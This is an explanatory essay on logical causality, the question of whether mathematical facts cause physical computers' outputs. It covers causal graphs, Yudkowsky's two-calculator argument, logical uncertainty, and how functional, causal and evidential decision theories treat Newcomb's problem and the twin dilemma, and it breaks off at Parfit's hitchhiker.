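# Logical causality: can mathematical facts cause what physical computers do?

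## What does it mean to say that a mathematical fact causes a physical event?

Logical causality is a proposed relation, similar to cause and effect, from logical or mathematical truths to physical events or other such truths. The idea comes mainly from decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose, where some writers treat events in the world as depending on the output of an abstract computation. Whether such a relation exists is an open question, partly because people use the term for quite different claims.

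Suppose someone types 678 × 987 into a pocket calculator and presses the equals key, and the screen shows 669186. There are two ways to explain why it shows that number. The physical explanation is that the keys closed certain contacts, currents ran through transistors laid out in a certain pattern, and the segments that form those six digits went dark. A patient engineer could trace this process from key to screen without mentioning multiplication. The mathematical explanation is that the screen shows 669186 because 678 × 987 is 669186.

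Both answers seem right, and they don't obviously compete. The engineer's answer covers everything that happened inside the calculator. But the arithmetical answer lets a person predict what a calculator she has never opened will display, even if it is built from different parts, such as gears, as long as it multiplies correctly. The puzzle is what "because" means in the arithmetical answer. If it means the same thing as in the engineer's answer, then a fact about numbers has caused something to happen in a piece of hardware.

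### The fact and the machine

It is a necessary truth that 678 × 987 equals 669186, meaning that it could not have been otherwise. The screen would have shown something else if the battery had been flat or the factory had wired the circuit wrongly, but the product would still have been 669186. Here, "logical fact" means any truth of this kind, including the output of any fully specified computation.

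The computation must be fully specified. *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010), a paper from what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the source of this calculator example, distinguishes computations from algorithms. An algorithm is a template, such as "multiply by X", whose output varies with X and with the number fed in. Setting X to 987 and feeding in 678 gives a computation, which has one fixed output. Multiplication in general has no single output, so there is no fact about "what multiplication gives" for a screen to depend on.

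Numbers and computations, if they exist, are abstract objects with no location, date or mass. Platonists hold that they do exist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems*, platonists take algorithms to be abstract objects, while their opponents take the same formalism to be a description that a physical system may or may not satisfy. Both sides have to explain how a physical machine can compute a product. Philosophers use the term "implementation" for the relation between the physical system and the abstract function. On the simplest account, due to Hilary Putnam, a machine implements a computation if its physical states can be paired with the computation's states so that whenever the machine is in a state paired with one stage of the computation, it goes on to a state paired with the next. Many find this too lenient and add conditions, such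 as that the earlier physical state must cause the later one. A physical computation is then a physical process that implements an abstract computation.

The word "output" can mean the pattern on a calculator's screen, which a stray cosmic ray could change, or the number that the computation yields, which could not have been different. In logical causality, if there is such a thing, the number causes the pattern.

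### Being unsure of a product

Before the digits appear, most people do not know what 678 × 987 is. They know both numbers and how to multiply, but they haven't worked out the answer. Uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows is called logical uncertainty.

Uncertainty about the result of a calculation fits badly with ordinary probability theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) includes among the standard rules that a tautology has probability 1 and a contradiction has probability 0. If that rule extends to arithmetic, 669186 has probability 1 even for a reasoner who hasn't worked out the product. Yudkowsky considers a related complaint from statisticians, that the product is a fixed value rather than a random variable, so its probability can only be 0 or 1. His first reply, which draws on the physicist E. T. Jaynes, is that textbook "random"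 variables are rarely physically random either. The balls in a churning barrel of 30 red and 10 white may well move deterministically, and the 75% probability people give to drawing a red one expresses their ignorance of those movements rather than a physical property of the balls.

His stronger reply is about choice. Suppose a trustworthy source has told someone that the product is either 669186 or 669168, and she must accept one of two gambles. In the first, she is shot if the product is 669186. In the second, she is shot unless a fair coin lands heads four times in a row. If she is sensible and can't do the multiplication in time, she takes the first gamble, because the second has a fifteen in sixteen chance of killing her. The product is in fact 669186, so she dies, but her choice was still sensible. With enough such offers, one could show that she treats her ignorance of the product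 much as she would treat ignorance of a single coin toss, giving each answer a probability of about 50%.

This argument seems persuasive. It shows that an agent who has to act needs some number to represent its ignorance of arithmetic, but it doesn't show where that number should come from, and Yudkowsky leaves that open. The argument also depends on the agent's limits, because a logically omniscient agent, one that knew every consequence of its beliefs, would have no logical uncertainty.

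### Causal graphs

People who believe in logical causality usually express it in a notation that statisticians and computer scientists developed for ordinary causes. *Causal Inference* (Wang, Richardson and Robins, 2025) describes the field behind that notation as the science of understanding the consequences of interventions. The field's main diagram is the causal graph, in which arrows run into each variable from the variables it directly depends on (its "parents"). The arrows must not form loops.

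In the textbook example, the season affects whether it rains and whether the sprinkler is on, and each of those affects whether the pavement is wet. So there are arrows from season to rain and to sprinkler, and from each of those to wetness, but none directly from season to wetness. The missing arrow means that once we know whether it rained and whether the sprinkler ran, the season gives no further information about whether the pavement is wet. We say that rain and sprinkler together "screen off" the season from wetness. In general, A screens off B from C when P(C | A, B) = P(C | A), where the bar means "given".

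The Markov condition makes this a rule for the whole graph: given its parents, each variable is independent of everything except the variables downstream of it. The probability of any complete state of affairs then breaks up into small factors, one for each variable:

P(season, rain, sprinkler, wet) = P(season) × P(rain | season) × P(sprinkler | season) × P(wet | rain, sprinkler)

A graph can fail this test, usually because it omits a common cause. In Yudkowsky's example, someone rolls a die, writes the result on two slips of paper, and sends one to Mongolia and the other to Neptune. At each place a helper rolls another die and adds the two numbers. A graph with only the helpers' dice and their sums implies that the two sums are independent. But if the sum in Mongolia is 10, the slip must show at least 4, so the sum on Neptune must be at least 5. Adding the original die to the graph, with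 an arrow to each sum, fixes the problem, because the sums are independent once we know what the slips show. Following the computer scientist Judea Pearl, Yudkowsky takes an unexplained correlation as a sign that the causal account is incomplete.

That is a good working rule, though it has exceptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on causal models lists three kinds of case in which the Markov condition typically fails even for a correct graph. First, certain pairs of quantum particles give correlated measurements with no local common cause to screen one off from the other. Second, a common cause that we describe too coarsely (pressure as merely "high" or "low") may leave some correlation behind. Third, variables may overlap in meaning. If X, Y and Z are unrelated quantities, the sums X + Y and Y + Z will correlate because both contain Y, though neither sum causes the other.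 This third case is especially relevant when a variable stands for a mathematical fact, because mathematical facts often overlap in content.

### Seeing and doing

So far the arrows have only recorded patterns of information, and information goes both ways. Rain and a wet pavement, for example, are each evidence of the other. An arrow gets its direction from the difference between observing a variable and setting it.

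Suppose that in summer it rains on 20% of days, the sprinkler runs on 30% of days regardless of rain, and the pavement is wet exactly when at least one of these has happened. The pavement is then dry on 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of days and wet on 44%. If you see that the pavement is wet, the probability of rain rises from 20% to 0.20 / 0.44, or about 45%. If you instead wet the pavement yourself with a hose, the probability of rain stays at 20%, because you already know why the pavement is wet.

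Pearl's do-operator captures the hose. To set a variable by hand, cut the arrows into it, fix its value, and recompute whatever lies downstream. In symbols, P(rain | wet) is about 0.45 while P(rain | do(wet)) is 0.20. Downstream effects survive the cut, so a hosed pavement is just as slippery as a rained-on one. (Yudkowsky calls this operation the "do-calculus". Strictly, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Causal Models* sets out, that name belongs to a set of three rules for trading do-expressions for ordinary conditional probabilities.)

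The same operation lets an experimenter find out which way a causal arrow points. Rain and wet pavements occur together, which could be because rain wets pavements, wet pavements cause rain, or some hidden third thing causes both. If the experimenter hoses the pavement, no rain follows, so wet pavements don't cause rain. Seeding the clouds makes the pavement wet, so a hidden common cause can't be the full explanation, and rain must cause wet pavements.

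This treatment is hard to apply to mathematical facts for two reasons. First, nobody can set 678 × 987 to another value and watch what the screen does. Second, equations have no built-in direction. Pearl's arrows work like assignments in a computer program, where "compute y by adding b to x" and "compute x by subtracting b from y" are different instructions. In algebra, y = x + b and x = y − b are the same equation, so arrows that start from arithmetic must get their direction from something else.

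According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, causal models presuppose a broadly "difference-making" idea of cause, in which, roughly, X causes Y if changing X can change Y. They do not require an account of a physical process that connects the two. This makes it easier to put a number in a causal graph, but leaves open what we are claiming about the world when we do.

### Three claims in the same words

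Suppose someone adds a variable for the product of 678 and 987 to the causal graph of a calculator, with an arrow from it to the screen. We can call such a variable a logical node. If she then says that logical facts cause physical outcomes, what is she claiming?

The claim that a mathematical fact causes a physical event can be meant literally. On this metaphysical reading, the fact produces the event, much as rain wets a pavement. When a computer multiplies two numbers, their product is a cause of its output, along with the battery and the circuits. Anyone who holds this view must explain how something with no place or date can bring anything about, and what the product contributes that the engineer's explanation doesn't already cover. They must also explain how the product can make a difference when it could not have had another value. Philosophers' theories of causation disagree about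 how many of these requirements a cause must meet.

She might mean only that the fact explains the event without producing it. For example, you can't arrange seven square tiles in a rectangle two tiles wide because seven is odd, though its oddness exerts no force on the tiles. Similarly, a tree has eighty rings because it is eighty years old, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) notes that it is controversial whether a tree's age causes its rings or the two are merely linked through rainfall, seasons and periods of growth. On the explanatory reading, an account of every transistor in the calculator would still leave something about the display unexplained if it omitted the arithmetic. This reading would be wrong if the arithmetical answer were only a convenient summary of the engineer's answer.

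She might instead be describing her own beliefs. On this representational reading, a reasoner with limited computing power has good reason to draw the arrow, because her beliefs about the product and the screen are related in the way that beliefs about causes and effects are. This is Yudkowsky's position. He warns against taking the graph to mean that there is a "little Platonic calculation floating out in space somewhere", and claims only that our uncertainty about computation "exhibits causelike behavior", in that it follows the same rules of dependence and screening off. He points out that fundamental physics has no object called a calculator either, yet a graph with a node labelled "calculator" can still predict well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on counterfactuals provides independent support for thinking of graphs this way. It reports the psychologist Steven Sloman's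 view that such networks suit biological minds because they must act on uncertain information with limited computational resources.

The representational claim, unlike the other two, is judged by whether the graph gives good predictions and good advice, and whether a reasoner could do as well without the extra node. The answer depends on the reasoner, since a logically omniscient agent would have no use for the arrow. The post *operationalizing fdt* uses such a graph for functional decision theory, on which an agent should choose the output of its decision function that gives the best result, taking into account everything that computes that function. The post draws a "logical causal graph" for a decision puzzle and defines a "logical do-operator" on it, by explicit analogy with Pearl's. One can use this kind of analogy without first deciding whether mathematical facts have physical effects.

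A person can accept one of these readings and reject another, and accepting the modest one doesn't commit her to the bolder ones. She can draw the arrow for convenience and deny that arithmetic explains anything physical, or accept the explanation and think the arrow useless for making decisions. Causal models without logical nodes also raise the question of what an arrow commits us to. *Causal Models and Metaphysics*, McDonald's survey of how to interpret causal models in general, opens with Gallow's 2016 complaint that philosophers have done relatively little to work out exactly what endorsing one of these models commits someone to. The choice of reading rarely matters when the arrow runs from rain to a wet pavement, since nobody doubts that rain wets things, but when it runs from an arithmetical product to a screen, the dispute is mostly about which reading to choose.

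## Why do two separated calculators seem to share a mathematical cause?

The main argument for drawing a causal arrow from arithmetic to a calculator's screen uses two calculators. Yudkowsky puts one in Mongolia and the other on Neptune, both computing 678 × 987. Imagine a reasoner who has inspected every transistor in both machines. She knows how they are wired and which numbers they hold, and she has found no faults. She hasn't done the multiplication, but a trustworthy source has told her that the product is either 669186 or 669168. What should she expect the two screens to show?

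She should assign a probability of 0.5 to each screen showing 669186 and be sure that the two screens will match. If she then sees 669186 in Mongolia, she should conclude, hours before a radio signal could arrive from Neptune, that the screen there shows it too. These expectations are hard to dispute, but an ordinary causal graph of the two machines gives different ones.

### The missing node

The ordinary graph starts with the factory, F, that made both calculators. One arrow runs from F to M, the state of the machine in Mongolia, and another runs from F to N, the state of the machine on Neptune. Another arrow runs from each state to that machine's screen. The graph includes the factory because machines from the same production line might share a defect, so a wrong answer from one would make a wrong answer from the other more likely.

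But our reasoner already knows M and N. By the Markov condition, M screens off the Mongolian screen from the factory and from everything on Neptune, and N does the same for the other screen. So the graph treats the screens as independent, and she has to multiply:

P(both show 669186 | M, N) = 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

The sensible answer is 0.5, because if the product is 669186 then both screens will show it. To get that answer, Yudkowsky adds a logical node for the output of the abstract computation, which we can call L, with an arrow to each screen. L is 669186 or 669168 with probability 0.5 each, and a working machine displays whatever L is:

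P(both show 669186 | M, N) = (0.5 × 1 × 1) + (0.5 × 0 × 0) = 0.5

The two graphs differ in every row:

| Mongolia | Neptune | Without L | With L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 669186 | 669186 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 669186 | 669168 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 669168 | 669186 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 669168 | 669168 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

A causal arrow from one screen to the other would also give the numbers in the last column, but it would absurdly imply that rewiring the display in Mongolia could change the display on Neptune. A hidden physical link is also ruled out, because the reasoner has inspected everything physical that could matter. The product seems to be the only thing left that the two screens could have in common.

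Suppose the two slips of paper that carried the same die roll to Mongolia and Neptune are in sealed envelopes. Anyone who opens one envelope learns what is in the other, though no signal has passed between them. If we had read both slips before they left, opening one envelope would teach us nothing about the other, so full knowledge of the envelopes' initial state removes the correlation. The same knowledge doesn't remove the correlation between the calculators, because a person can know everything about a calculator's initial state and still not know what it will display.

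The two calculators seem to share a mathematical cause because standard causal graphs have no place for ignorance of a calculation's result. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky's earlier and shorter account, describes a causal graph as a chain of deterministic functions plus a set of unknown, uncorrelated background factors. Everything the reasoner doesn't know is supposed to be among those factors, as the number on the die is. But the reasoner with the calculators knows the function and its inputs, and lacks only the function's value at those inputs. If she treats that value as a background factor for each machine, the two factors will be the same piece of missing arithmetic, so they will correlate perfectly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) reports a 1991 theorem by Pearl and Verma that the Markov condition holds if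 the background factors are independent of one another. Here they aren't, and L takes out what they share so that the rest is independent again.

### What the wrong graph costs

Someone who trusts the graph without L can lose money by betting on it. She gives a probability of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 to the screens showing different numbers, so she will pay 40 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if they differ. The ticket never pays, so if a bookmaker sells her one on each of a thousand multiplications, she loses $400, whatever the products are.

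She will also sell for 30 cents a ticket that pays a dollar if both screens show 669186, because her graph implies it is worth 25 cents. Anyone who understands the machines and hasn't done the sum would value it at 50 cents. Even after seeing 669186 in Mongolia, she will think an even-money bet on 669168 appearing on Neptune is fair.

The four probabilities in her column add up to 1, and nothing in the probability calculus forbids them. Her mistake is to give half her confidence to outcomes that a moment's thought would rule out. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, a draft article from a website of technical explanations, gives the example of 91, which looks prime but is 7 × 13. Someone who hasn't found the factors can't yet tell that 91 being prime is impossible, but she can tell immediately that it can't be prime on some occasions and composite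 on others. The article concludes that anyone who has to imagine 91 being prime should at least imagine it being prime all the time. In the same way, the reasoner can't yet tell that 669168 is the wrong product, but she can tell that the product is the same in Mongolia and on Neptune.

### Calculators that make mistakes

So far the machines have worked perfectly, so a simple rule that identical machines agree would explain their results as well as a node would. The case for the node is stronger when the machines are slightly unreliable. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* describes three calculators computing 123 × 456, with a small random factor in their transistors. Two show 56,088 and the third shows 56,086. Most people would conclude that the answer is probably 56,088.

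To put numbers on this, suppose the answer must be one of those two, that each is equally likely beforehand, and that each machine independently shows the right one 90% of the time. The probability that the answer is 56,088 is then

(0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.081 / 0.090 = 0.9

and a fourth calculator would show 56,088 with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. This is how a doctor reasons from three symptoms to a disease, and from the disease to a fourth symptom. The rule that identical machines agree is no help here, since these machines disagree. A node for the right answer, with each screen as an error-prone effect of it, handles the case easily.

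Yudkowsky was unsure whether this graph was correct. In the comments on Gary Drescher's 2010 post *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)*, Yudkowsky considered two calculators that show 17 and one that shows 18. He was fairly confident that his own brain pictured a single "Platonic answer" with three unreliable descendants, but he suspected that a more principled graph would express uncertainty about *which* mathematical fact affects each calculator. A bad transistor can turn a machine that adds correctly into one that flawlessly computes something slightly different, and 18 may be the right answer to that other problem. The graph would then need several logical nodes, along with physical "gates" that determine which of them reaches each screen. This would make the graph more complicated and the machine's physical details much more important.

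### A reasoner who already knows the product

A logically omniscient reasoner has no use for L. After inspecting the machines, she would know that both screens would show 669186. Each result would have probability 1, so the joint probability would be 1 × 1 = 1, and the ordinary graph would give the right answer. She could add L to the graph, but it would be a constant, and learning its value would give her no information.

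A reasoner who isn't omniscient can also remove the node L. The last digits of 678 and 987 are 8 and 7, and 8 × 7 = 56, so the product must end in 6, which rules out 669168. A reasoner who notices this no longer needs L, even though the calculators haven't changed.

It is tempting to conclude that the arrow from the product is just a mark of ignorance, while the arrow from rain to a wet pavement is something more solid. That's partly right. But if the weather is deterministic, someone who knew its complete state would give rain and a wet pavement a probability of 1 each, and the correlation between them would vanish from her beliefs as well. The difference is that she would still have a reason to keep the arrow. It would help her work out what would happen if someone put up an awning or seeded a cloud. Nobody can change the product of 678 and 987 while leaving the calculators alone, so it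 is less clear what the arrow from L would be for once the ignorance has gone. (Decision theorists who use logical nodes have an answer, which is that an agent can treat its own choice as fixing one.)

### From correlated beliefs to a common cause

Yudkowsky's argument infers a shared cause from a correlation. The classic source for this kind of inference is the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's common cause principle, published posthumously in 1956. It holds that if two events are positively correlated and neither causes the other, they have an earlier common cause that screens them off from each other. His example is a theatre troupe whose leading man and leading lady tend to fall ill on the same nights. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, each is ill on 17% of nights. If the illnesses were independent, both would be ill on about 2.9% of nights, but both are ill on 7.3%.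 The common cause is the food at the restaurants where they both eat, which is sometimes bad.

The common cause principle, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, doesn't apply to the calculators. It concerns objective probabilities, which belong to the events themselves and don't depend on what anyone knows. Two working calculators set to 678 × 987 will show 669186 every time. The objective probability of each display is 1, and so is the probability of both, so there is no objective correlation to explain. The principle also requires that the common cause come before its effects and have some chance of not happening. The product of two numbers doesn't happen at any time, and it had no chance of being different.

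So the principle doesn't show that the screens have a mathematical common cause, because the correlation is in the reasoner's degrees of belief. Yudkowsky needs a different principle to get from that correlation to L, one that requires a shared node wherever ignorance is correlated. That seems a good rule for organizing one's beliefs, but it is much less obvious that every node it adds represents a cause.

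The argument has a related gap. L screens the two displays off from each other, as a common cause would, but many things that aren't common causes can do that too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Confusions Involving the Common Cause Principle* warns that something can meet all of Reichenbach's probability conditions and still not be a common cause. Suppose the reasoner has a third working calculator on her desk, also set to 678 × 987. Once she reads its display, she knows what the other two will show, so neither gives her further information about the other. Her desk calculator therefore screens them off as well as L does, but it doesn't cause either display.

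A defender of L can reply that the desk calculator can't be what makes the other two agree, because they would still agree if someone smashed it. This is a fair reply, but it relies on our being able to interfere with the desk calculator and see that nothing changes elsewhere. We can't interfere with the product, so we can't use the same test to show that L passes where the desk calculator fails.

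### Is arithmetic really what the machines share?

A sceptic could also accept the extra node but deny that it has anything to do with mathematics. For example, a shopkeeper who can't multiply might have noticed that calculators of a certain model always display the same digits after the same keystrokes, and been told that these keystrokes produce either 669186 or 669168. She too gives each display a probability of 0.5 and is certain that the screens will match. Her shared node stands for whatever this model displays after these keystrokes, which to her is an ordinary empirical fact, like the unknown boiling point of some liquid. Her graph gives the same probabilities as the one with L, so we can't infer from them that the node is mathematical.

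The inspection rules out this reading. The reasoner in Yudkowsky's case knows how the circuits are laid out and how transistors behave. What this model of calculator displays after these keystrokes follows from what she already knows, but she hasn't worked it out. Her uncertainty is therefore logical, while the shopkeeper's is partly about how the machines are built.

Even so, the logical fact she lacks might be that a circuit wired this way, starting from this state, ends up in that one, rather than a fact about multiplication. If the two machines are identical, that single fact covers both, and the reasoner never needs to think about products. The argument works better if the machines have different designs. Suppose the calculator in Mongolia uses gears. Then no single fact about circuits covers both machines, but both still multiply. That is a contingent fact, which the reasoner has to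 learn by inspection, since the factory could have built something else. Knowing it doesn't tell her which number the machines will show, because she still doesn't know the product, which is the unknown they share.

Drescher raises a difficulty for both sides of this dispute. Yudkowsky had suggested to him that a decision theory might treat mathematical knowledge gained by reasoning differently from mathematical knowledge gained by observing something physical. In *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)*, Drescher doubts that the distinction is meaningful. If he gives a conjecture to an automatic theorem prover and it reports that the conjecture is true, has he learned this by mathematical reasoning, which the computer carried out, or by looking at a screen? If this question has no good answer, the sceptic's contrast between an empirical regularity and a mathematical fact is less sharp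 than it looked, because someone could learn either from the same observation. But special rules for logical nodes also become harder to justify.

### What a useful node commits us to

If the reasoner does need L, we learn something about the calculators, not only about her. L improves her predictions only because both machines multiply and have the same inputs. If the machine on Neptune added its inputs instead, an arrow from L to its screen would mislead her. So whether L is useful depends on physical facts that she could get wrong.

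Yudkowsky's argument supports his own modest claim that our *uncertainty* about the computation behaves like a cause. It doesn't show that the product is a further thing in the world that acts on the machines. The premises describe what a sensible person with limited computing power would believe and how she would bet, and the conclusion describes a good way for her to organise those beliefs. The bolder claim that the arithmetic produces the display needs another premise connecting the best way to organise her beliefs with what causes what, and the calculator example doesn't supply one.

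The argument also has a more practical limit, because it covers only machines that perform the same known computation, perhaps with occasional errors. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* acknowledges that the theory is incomplete when one computation depends on another, when two computations are correlated to an uncertain degree, or when one reasons abstractly about another without simulating it. Years later, Arbital acknowledged that there was still no general algorithm for building causal models that include logical facts, and that it wasn't clear whether graphs like Yudkowsky's could represent anything more complicated than one exact algorithm running in two places.

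## How does a decision theory use an arrow from mathematics to the world?

The reasoner with two calculators wanted the product only to predict what the screens would show. Suppose instead that the computation running in two places is the one she uses to make a decision. She doesn't know its output yet, just as she didn't know the product, but she will learn it by deciding. If arrows run from that output to her own behaviour and to other things in the world, she can ask which output would be best given all of those arrows.

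### Newcomb's problem and the twin dilemma

The physicist William Newcomb devised the best-known test of this idea, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. In Newcomb's problem, an agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she expected the agent to take only that box, and left it empty if she expected the agent to take both. Nothing the agent does now can change what is in the box.

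In the twin dilemma, the agent plays against an exact copy of herself in another room. Each can cooperate or defect, and they can't communicate. The agent's own payoffs are:

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 2 | 0 |
| **Agent defects** | 3 | 1 |

In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes brings in an extra $1,000 whether the opaque box is full or empty, and in the twin dilemma, defecting earns an extra point whether the twin cooperates or defects. Yet agents who choose for these reasons usually leave Newcomb's problem with only $1,000, and they get 1 point from the twin dilemma when they could have had 2.

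### Three ways to suppose that one acts

There are three main theories of what to do here. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, write them as variants of one formula. All three have an agent maximise expected utility, which is the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. They differ in how the agent should suppose that she takes a given option. With U for utility and E for expected value, she maximises:

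- **Evidential decision theory (EDT):** E[U | act]
- **Causal decision theory (CDT):** E[U | do(act)]
- **Functional decision theory (FDT):** E[U | do(my decision function's output)]

An EDT agent treats each act as a piece of news and chooses the one she would be happiest to hear about. If she learned that she had taken one box, she would be 99% sure that it was full:

One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

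Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

So she takes one box. A CDT agent sets her act by hand, as the experimenter with the hose set the wetness of the pavement. This cuts the arrow into the act from her own predisposition, which was the only thing connecting the act with the prediction. Her probability that the opaque box is full, p, is therefore the same for both acts:

One box: p × $1,000,000

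Both boxes: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

She finds that taking both is better by exactly $1,000, whatever p is.

An FDT agent also uses the do-operator, but she applies it to a logical node, the output of the function by which she decides. One arrow runs from that node to her act and another to the prediction, because the predictor worked out what that function would return. When she sets the node to "one box", the probability that the opaque box is full becomes 0.99, and when she sets it to "both", it becomes 0.01. Her expected payoffs are the same as the EDT agent's, $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for both, so she takes one box. With these sums of money, one-boxing comes out ahead as long as the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

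The same analysis applies to the twin dilemma. If q is the probability that the twin cooperates, a CDT agent expects 2q from cooperating and 3q + (1 − q) = 2q + 1 from defecting, so she defects whatever q is. An FDT agent uses a graph in which one node has arrows to both players' acts. Setting that node to "cooperate" gives her 2 and setting it to "defect" gives her 1, so she cooperates.

Yudkowsky's earlier timeless decision theory works in much the same way. A computation works out, for each of its possible outputs, how good the world would be if it returned that output everywhere it runs, and then returns the output with the best result. The agent's model of the world has to include the output of the procedure that uses the model. This need not be circular, because the model needs only a name for that output, not its value, and computer scientists have long known how to write programs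 that contain an accurate description of themselves.

Someone might object that an FDT agent can predict her own choice. If she is nearly certain that she will take one box, she should also be nearly certain that it is full, so she should take both and get the extra $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that when she imagines taking both boxes, she has to imagine her decision function returning "both", and in that case the predictor would probably have left the box empty. A causal decision theorist will say this is a mistake, because the box is already full or empty and she should imagine her act changing while its contents stay the same.

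The argument that two-boxing is better "whatever is in the box" depends on what we hold fixed. If we hold the contents fixed, two-boxing yields $1,000 more than one-boxing, but if we hold fixed the match between prediction and choice, it yields $979,000 less. I don't think either side can appeal to the arithmetic without first assuming its own answer.

### What the arrow leaves out

EDT and FDT give the same figures in both problems, but the arrows matter when an act is evidence of something that doesn't depend on the agent's decision function. In an imaginary medical case that Yudkowsky describes, chewing gum helps to prevent fatal throat abscesses. Among people with a certain gene, 89% of those who chew gum die of abscesses, compared with 99% of those who don't. Among people without the gene, the figures are 8% and 11%. But the gene also makes people want to chew gum. If 90% of chewers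 and 10% of non-chewers have the gene, about 81% of chewers die, compared with about 20% of non-chewers.

An EDT agent who knows only these statistics will avoid gum, because learning that she chews it would be bad news. A CDT agent will chew, because gum lowers her risk whether or not she has the gene. An FDT agent will chew too. Whether she has the gene doesn't depend on any computation of her decision function, so she draws no arrow from the function's output to the gene, and the gene's probability stays the same when she sets the output by hand.

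Defenders of EDT reply that an agent who notices her own craving for gum already has the evidence about the gene, so deciding to chew adds nothing. Yudkowsky and Soares also object to a similar problem about smoking, calling it "badly confused" because it requires agents to be unsure of their own desires. Such problems still show what the arrows are for, because an FDT agent keeps the correlation between her choice and the prediction but drops the one between her choice and her genes.

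For this selective treatment, Yudkowsky and Soares use the term "subjunctive dependence", which leaves open whether mathematical facts are causes. When two physical systems compute the same function, their behaviour depends subjunctively on that function. Ordinary causal dependence is a special case. For example, if a scribe copies down a calculator's output, her writing depends on the calculator both causally and subjunctively. If two calculators are both pink by coincidence, neither colour depends on the other in either sense. Levinstein and Soares write in *Cheating Death in Damascus* that implementations of one function give identical results "for logical rather than causal reasons". Yudkowsky and Soares say they are agnostic about what kind of thing a computation is.

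### Which node should the agent set?

An agent who accepts causal graphs still has to decide which variable to set when she imagines choosing. Anna Salamon's 2009 post *Decision theory* gives three candidates. The agent could set her act, as in causal decision theory. She could set the physical circuitry between her senses and her actions. Or she could set the output of the abstract algorithm that this circuitry implements, as in timeless decision theory.

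An agent who sets her innards takes one box in Newcomb's problem, provided that the predictor scanned her brain. If she had one-boxing innards, the scan would have shown it, and the predictor would have filled the box. This chain of causes is entirely physical and doesn't involve mathematics. But in a prisoner's dilemma against someone who happens to run the same algorithm and has never examined her, she defects, because her innards have no effect on that person. An agent who sets the algorithm's output would cooperate in the same situation.

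*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) makes the same distinction more precise. In its graphs, every variable is paired with a "mechanism" that determines how the variable depends on its parents. The mechanism of a decision is the agent's decision rule, which specifies what she would do given each possible observation. In Newcomb's problem, an arrow runs from the agent's decision rule to the mechanism of the prediction.

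In MacDermott and colleagues' version of the twin dilemma, both players run the same source code, which a compiler turns into a decision rule for each. To "intervene on my decision rule" could mean changing only what the compiler produced for me, which leaves my twin's rule unchanged. The two rules are then separate effects of a common cause, the shared code. It could also mean changing how the code compiles everywhere. My twin's rule then changes with mine, so the graph needs an arrow from my rule to hers. They call this second kind of graph a logical-causal model, because the variable the agent sets is abstract.

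They then separate the choice of arrows from another feature of FDT, which is how it treats observations. To see the difference, we need a variant of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts the million in the second box if she expects the agent to take only that box on seeing it full. Suppose the agent does see it full. If she takes this into account in the usual way, she compares $1,001,000 with $1,000,000 and takes both, whether she follows CDT or EDT. An FDT agent compares the two rules she might follow on seeing a full box, without assuming that she sees one. If her rule is to take one box, she expects

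0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010

because in the 1% of cases where the predictor is wrong, she finds the box empty and takes the $1,000. If her rule is to take both, she expects only $11,000. So she leaves the $1,000 behind, even though she can see the million.

Decision theorists call an agent "updateless" if she evaluates her options without first updating on what she has observed. Combining this feature with the three kinds of supposition gives six theories, and MacDermott and colleagues work out what each one recommends:

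| Theory | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb | Twin dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | one box | both | cooperate |
| CDT | both | both | defect |
| FDT with updating | one box | both | cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | one box | one box | cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | one box | one box | defect |
| FDT | one box | one box | cooperate |

The row for updateless CDT is the most informative. An updateless CDT agent sets her decision rule and follows only physical arrows, yet she takes one box in both versions of Newcomb's problem, because her rule physically influenced the prediction. So ignoring the observation makes the difference in transparent Newcomb, where FDT with updating still takes both boxes even though it has the logical arrow. The twin dilemma is the only case where the logical arrow makes a difference that updatelessness can't, because an agent with only physical arrows defects there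 however she treats her observations.

This suggests that Newcomb's problem, the most famous case in this literature, is not very good evidence for logical causality. Its predictor usually gets her information by examining the agent, which is a physical process. The logical arrow would be needed if the predictor had only ever studied a duplicate of the agent, but then the problem is really about copies. (The table also shows updateless EDT matching FDT in every column with no logical arrows at all, which makes it a serious rival.)

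### Seeing the effects of a choice before making it

Logical arrows create a difficulty that physical arrows don't. The philosopher Derek Parfit described a traveller who is dying in the desert when a driver stops. The driver will take her to town only if she will pay him once they get there. He can't enforce this, but he is excellent at telling whether people are lying. Suppose being rescued is worth 1,000 to her and paying costs 1.

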